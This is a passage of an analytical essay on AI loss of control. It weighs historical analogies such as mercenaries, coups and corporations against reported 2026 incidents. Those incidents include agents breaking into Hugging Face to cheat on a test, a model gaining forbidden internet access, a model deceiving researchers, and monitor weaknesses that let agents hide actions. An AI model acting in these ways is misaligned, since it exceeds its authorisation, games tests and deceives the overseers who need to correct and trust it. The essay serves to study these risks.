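OpenAI began shutting down the affected tests on 19 July and later quarantined the main model. It said in August that, immediately after the incident, it had also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. These decisions took effect, and no published account describes an agent preventing a shutdown. The belief that a developer can still switch off its systems held up in this case, but the shutdowns did not help the organisations the agents had already entered.

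OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to models intended for release, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

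In September another research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, even though OpenAI had tightened its controls. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

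On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. The cancellation was the best-timed of the year's reversals, because OpenAI acted on its test results before customers had the model.

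Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These measures might contain a model that oversteps its instructions, but they don't show that the new model is less inclined to do so. InfoCity also reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

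All these stops were temporary and mostly affected tests, training and a model nobody outside the company was using. Withdrawing agents from work that already depends on them would be harder. Anthropic could presumably shut down its 30,000 research agents, but more than 90% of its research and development now involves AI at AL3 or above, and much of that work would then stop or slow down. The commitments Selznick described made a partner harder to remove in the same way.

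Competition also discourages companies from pausing. Anthropic argued in June that if one company paused alone, it would only change which company was ahead, and it called for a way to verify a pause by several companies in different countries. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the company's stricter safety measures partly to the urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI. A company that expects others to catch up has a reason to keep its pauses short, so it may become unwilling to stop well before it loses the technical ability to do so.

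## How far the historical cases apply to AI

None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to a militia seizing a capital or a chancellor abolishing parliament. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI could still switch them off. Predictions about more powerful AI systems based on Hitler, the mamluks or the RSF are therefore arguments by analogy about a situation nobody has observed.

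### What an analogy can establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun as Earth does and that several have moons. He concluded it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited.

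"Plausibly" can mean that a conclusion is probable to some degree, or only that it deserves investigation. The second is much easier to establish. Nobody has found an acceptable rule for turning a list of similarities into a probability, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. Benjamin Franklin used analogy more carefully than Reid did. In 1749 he listed twelve resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity. He knew that metal points attracted laboratory electricity and thought they would probably attract lightning too, but he added, "Let the experiment be made."

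The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions for arguing by analogy. The feature carried over from one case to the other must be causally connected to the similarities between them, and the known differences must leave that connection intact. Sudan's army could not subdue the RSF by stopping its pay, because the RSF sold its own gold. The link between independent income and weaker control doesn't depend on soldiers being human, so it could also apply to an AI system that could get computing power from somebody other than its owner. Prigozhin's hatred of Shoigu also helped cause his mutiny, but there is much less reason to expect an AI system to have such grudges. The Sudanese case therefore gives AI developers a reason to check who else could supply a system with computing power, but no estimate of how likely a revolt would be.

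### The mercenary argument

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that first appeared in the journal SuperIntelligence, describes thirteen ways that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. It gives historical precedents for each. The third section compares such systems to mercenaries who turn on their employers, and its argument comes to this:

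1. An employer who hires a force stronger than his own guards is safe only while that force chooses to obey.
2. Pay and written contracts can't guarantee obedience once the force occupies the fortresses, the treasury and the centres of communication.
3. People may give superintelligent systems similar control over things they can't do without.
4. They may do this without fully binding the systems' interests to their own.
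5. Superintelligence therefore poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

The historical cases support only the first two premises. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these cases and still reject the third premise, because they expect companies to limit what AI systems are allowed to do. Someone who thinks training can give AI systems the right goals could likewise accept the cases and reject the fourth.

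The essay's ten cases include the mamluks, the Janissaries, the RSF, Wagner and the Praetorian Guard. The Praetorians, the Roman emperors' household troops, murdered one emperor when he tried to discipline them and auctioned the throne to his successor. Rulers in Britain after the Romans withdrew hired Germanic warriors to fight off raiders, and the warriors eventually took much of the country.

Some of the ten cases don't fit the argument very well. In the early 1980s IBM licensed the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft, which grew powerful by also licensing it to other manufacturers. IBM had agreed to allow this, so it was more a bad contract than a betrayal. The Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Haiti in 1802 deserted or changed sides partly because they didn't want to help re-enslave people. Many people would want an AI system to refuse an order like that.

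In other cases the employer broke the bargain first. Carthage delayed and reduced its mercenaries' wages before they mutinied. The Byzantine court had the leader of the Catalan Company murdered, and his men then devastated Thrace. These cases suggest that a strong force may turn on an employer who cheats it, which is a narrower lesson than the essay draws. They also give some support to Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have contracts that courts will enforce.

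All ten cases ended badly for the employer, which is a severe selection effect. One reader commented that most governments are not controlled by their national guards, and a reply agreed that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defences. Hundreds of Swiss Guards, for example, died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792. Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain since 1815, and most stayed loyal in 1857 when much of the Bengal army mutinied. The ten cases also don't show how often such forces betray their employers, because the essay doesn't say how many were hired. The rate would be 50% if rulers had hired 20 comparable forces, but only 1% if they had hired 1,000.

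A vivid case may also be false. Elsewhere the essay describes Soviet factories that met their quotas by making a few huge, useless nails, but a reader traced this story to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories are useful for conveying risks but not for making predictions, because most are too specific to be probable and involve events with simpler causes than real ones.

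### Testing the six control assumptions

AI developers have advantages that no earlier host had. They can make a thousand copies of an AI system and test how each responds to an invitation to join a coup. Al-Salih chose his mamluks as boys and controlled their upbringing, but he couldn't test them this way. An AI system also starts with no soldiers, voters or property, so it lacks the bargaining power that Hitler and Hemedti had from the beginning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, but the Chilean officers already commanded troops. An AI system would first have to recruit people or gain control of machines, which Chin thinks it could conceivably do through remote coordination.

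The belief that a dangerous actor will become more moderate has a better basis for AI than it had for Hitler or Wilders, provided that the change comes from training. Training can alter an AI system's dispositions directly, whereas office gave those politicians new incentives. Developers can also test the result far more thoroughly. If they give 1,000 copies of a system a realistic opportunity to take forbidden access and none takes it, they can be about 95% confident that the system would take it less than 0.3% of the time in such situations, assuming the trials are independent. But if the system can tell the test from a real opportunity, these results are no better evidence than a year of good behaviour from a politician who is waiting for his chance.

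Copying also threatens the host's advantage in numbers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) point out that human expertise takes years of training, while a company can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Copies may also fail together. Suppose an intruder can enter a building only if all ten guards are corrupt, and each guard independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The intruder gets in one time in ten billion, but that rises to one time in ten if the guards are copies of one AI model that always react alike.

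Copies of a model don't always react alike, because they receive different instructions and have different histories. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents refused to take part. But a company that uses copies of a model to supervise that model has fewer independent supervisors than it seems to.

Companies can record every command an agent runs, so they can know much more about its actions than the government in Khartoum knew about Hemedti's convoys. The reasons for those commands are harder to discover, because a model's decisions come from calculations with billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret, and its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Speed also weakens the information assumption. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Chin uses the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as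 a precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set off automated selling by trading algorithms, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in less than half an hour.

An AI system needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and its owner can cut these off more completely than Russia's defence ministry could cut off Wagner's ammunition. The owner loses this power if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, because then anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Competition also makes owners less willing to use this power. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI systems more authority. Schleicher and Papen faced a similar pressure, because each risked losing Hitler's support to the other.

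Unlike destroying the Janissaries, shutting down a computer program doesn't require an army. The larger difficulty may be doing without it afterward. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to the OpenAI board's dismissal of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company could hardly have operated without the people who wanted him back. An AI system could be similarly hard to remove if a hospital or tax office couldn't work without it, even if nobody felt any loyalty to it.

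### Losing control without an enemy

One objection to these comparisons is that AI is a product. Unlike a mercenary, software has no ambitions of its own, so a company should repair or recall a misbehaving system as it would a faulty car. In reply, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts anything that can set goals as an actor, whether or not it is conscious. That includes corporations and AI systems whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. By this definition, the agents that kept attacking Hugging Face for days are arguably actors, even though their goal was only to pass a test.

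But people can also lose control to something that isn't an actor. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is different from being able to command an AI system. In their example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

They argue that control in this sense has four requirements. A person or organisation must be able to set goals and change them. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which they call "requisite variety". Finally, the goals of its parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

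AI can damage any of these without gaining power itself. If people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges become less able to establish the facts, even though no AI system has taken over their job. An organisation also loses capacity if it dismisses staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them, and the staff who remain may lose skills they no longer practise.

The definition is very broad. It covers a company that can't send out its invoices, which is a much less serious loss of control than Hindenburg's. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and they distinguish cases by asking who has lost control and at what level, since failing at a minor goal needn't mean failing at a major one. For a host, the practical test is whether it could still do its essential work after removing the newcomer. A ministry might have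 full legal authority over its AI systems, complete logs and a working off switch, and still be unable to do its essential work without the systems.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because economies and states need people to function. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour for over a century. If AI systems replace workers, people earn less and have less influence as consumers. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

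Suppose a general strike would cost a government 60% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later supply 95% of its revenue, the same strike would cost it at most 5%. Citizens would still have the legal right to strike, but they would have much less bargaining power.

Citizens could still vote to raise taxes on AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making such corrections harder. The researchers also expect the change to be hard to notice at first, and no AI system would have to plan it. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while their share of economic influence shrank. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

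This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI systems stay worse than people at much essential work, employers and governments will still need people, who will then keep more of their influence. The argument also assumes that governments will fail to respond while voters still have power over them, which could happen but depends on politics as well as technology.

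The closest historical parallel to gradual disempowerment by AI is the Tennessee Valley Authority, where the agricultural colleges changed the agency's policies without trying to overthrow it. A supervisor looking for hidden weapons or secret messages would have found nothing wrong. The parallel is imperfect because the colleges knew what they wanted from the agency, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI system to want anything from the institution it works in.

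### Corporations and other comparisons

Mercenaries are one of many possible comparisons for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies and describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy and AI law. Four common analogies lead to quite different expectations.

| AI compared to | What would go wrong | Obvious safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mercenaries | The force turns on its employer when it is strong enough | Keep it weaker than the employer's own forces |
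| A corporation | It pursues its goals at other people's expense and influences the law | Liability, audits and limits on its power |
| A consumer product | Some versions have dangerous defects | Testing and recalls |
| A more intelligent species | It takes resources that others need to survive | Don't create it |

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used comparisons like these to make a starting estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. His evidence about new species included the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and his evidence about products included recalls of cars and drugs. The estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them.

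Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer the other's comparison with one that suits it better. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. In his figures, the comparison with humanity's effect on other animals is the most worrying. He is right that it is useful to know what an estimate relies on, but a government can learn little from such a wide range about how much risk it is taking.

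The comparison with corporations is more reassuring than the one with mercenaries. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman compares AI to states and corporations, which he describes as artificial agents that people built and have lived with for centuries. They can outlive their members, hold more power than any individual and act without a conscience. Yet legislatures and courts have often restrained corporations with tools such as liability and competition law. If AI is similar, it may do serious harm at times, but people could gradually bring it under control. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a New Yorker review that discusses the book, questions this kind of reassurance. A superintelligence with the morals of a murderous sociopath would be new, so earlier successes would give little reason to expect another.

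Corporations have also escaped control for long periods. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the East India Company as a warning. The company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament passed its first major act to regulate the company's rule in 1773, but didn't transfer the government of India to the Crown until 1858, after a large rebellion. Gradual legal control may therefore come too late for the people living under the corporation, and AI systems are changing much faster than the company did.

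Corporations also differ from AI systems in an essential way, which Hesse's second condition rules out. A corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, give documents to a journalist or go to prison. The law controls corporations largely by giving those people reasons to obey it. When the Crown took over from the East India Company, it could keep many of the same administrators and give them new instructions. If an AI system had already replaced the staff of a tax office, a government that wanted to remove the system would not have those staff to rely on.
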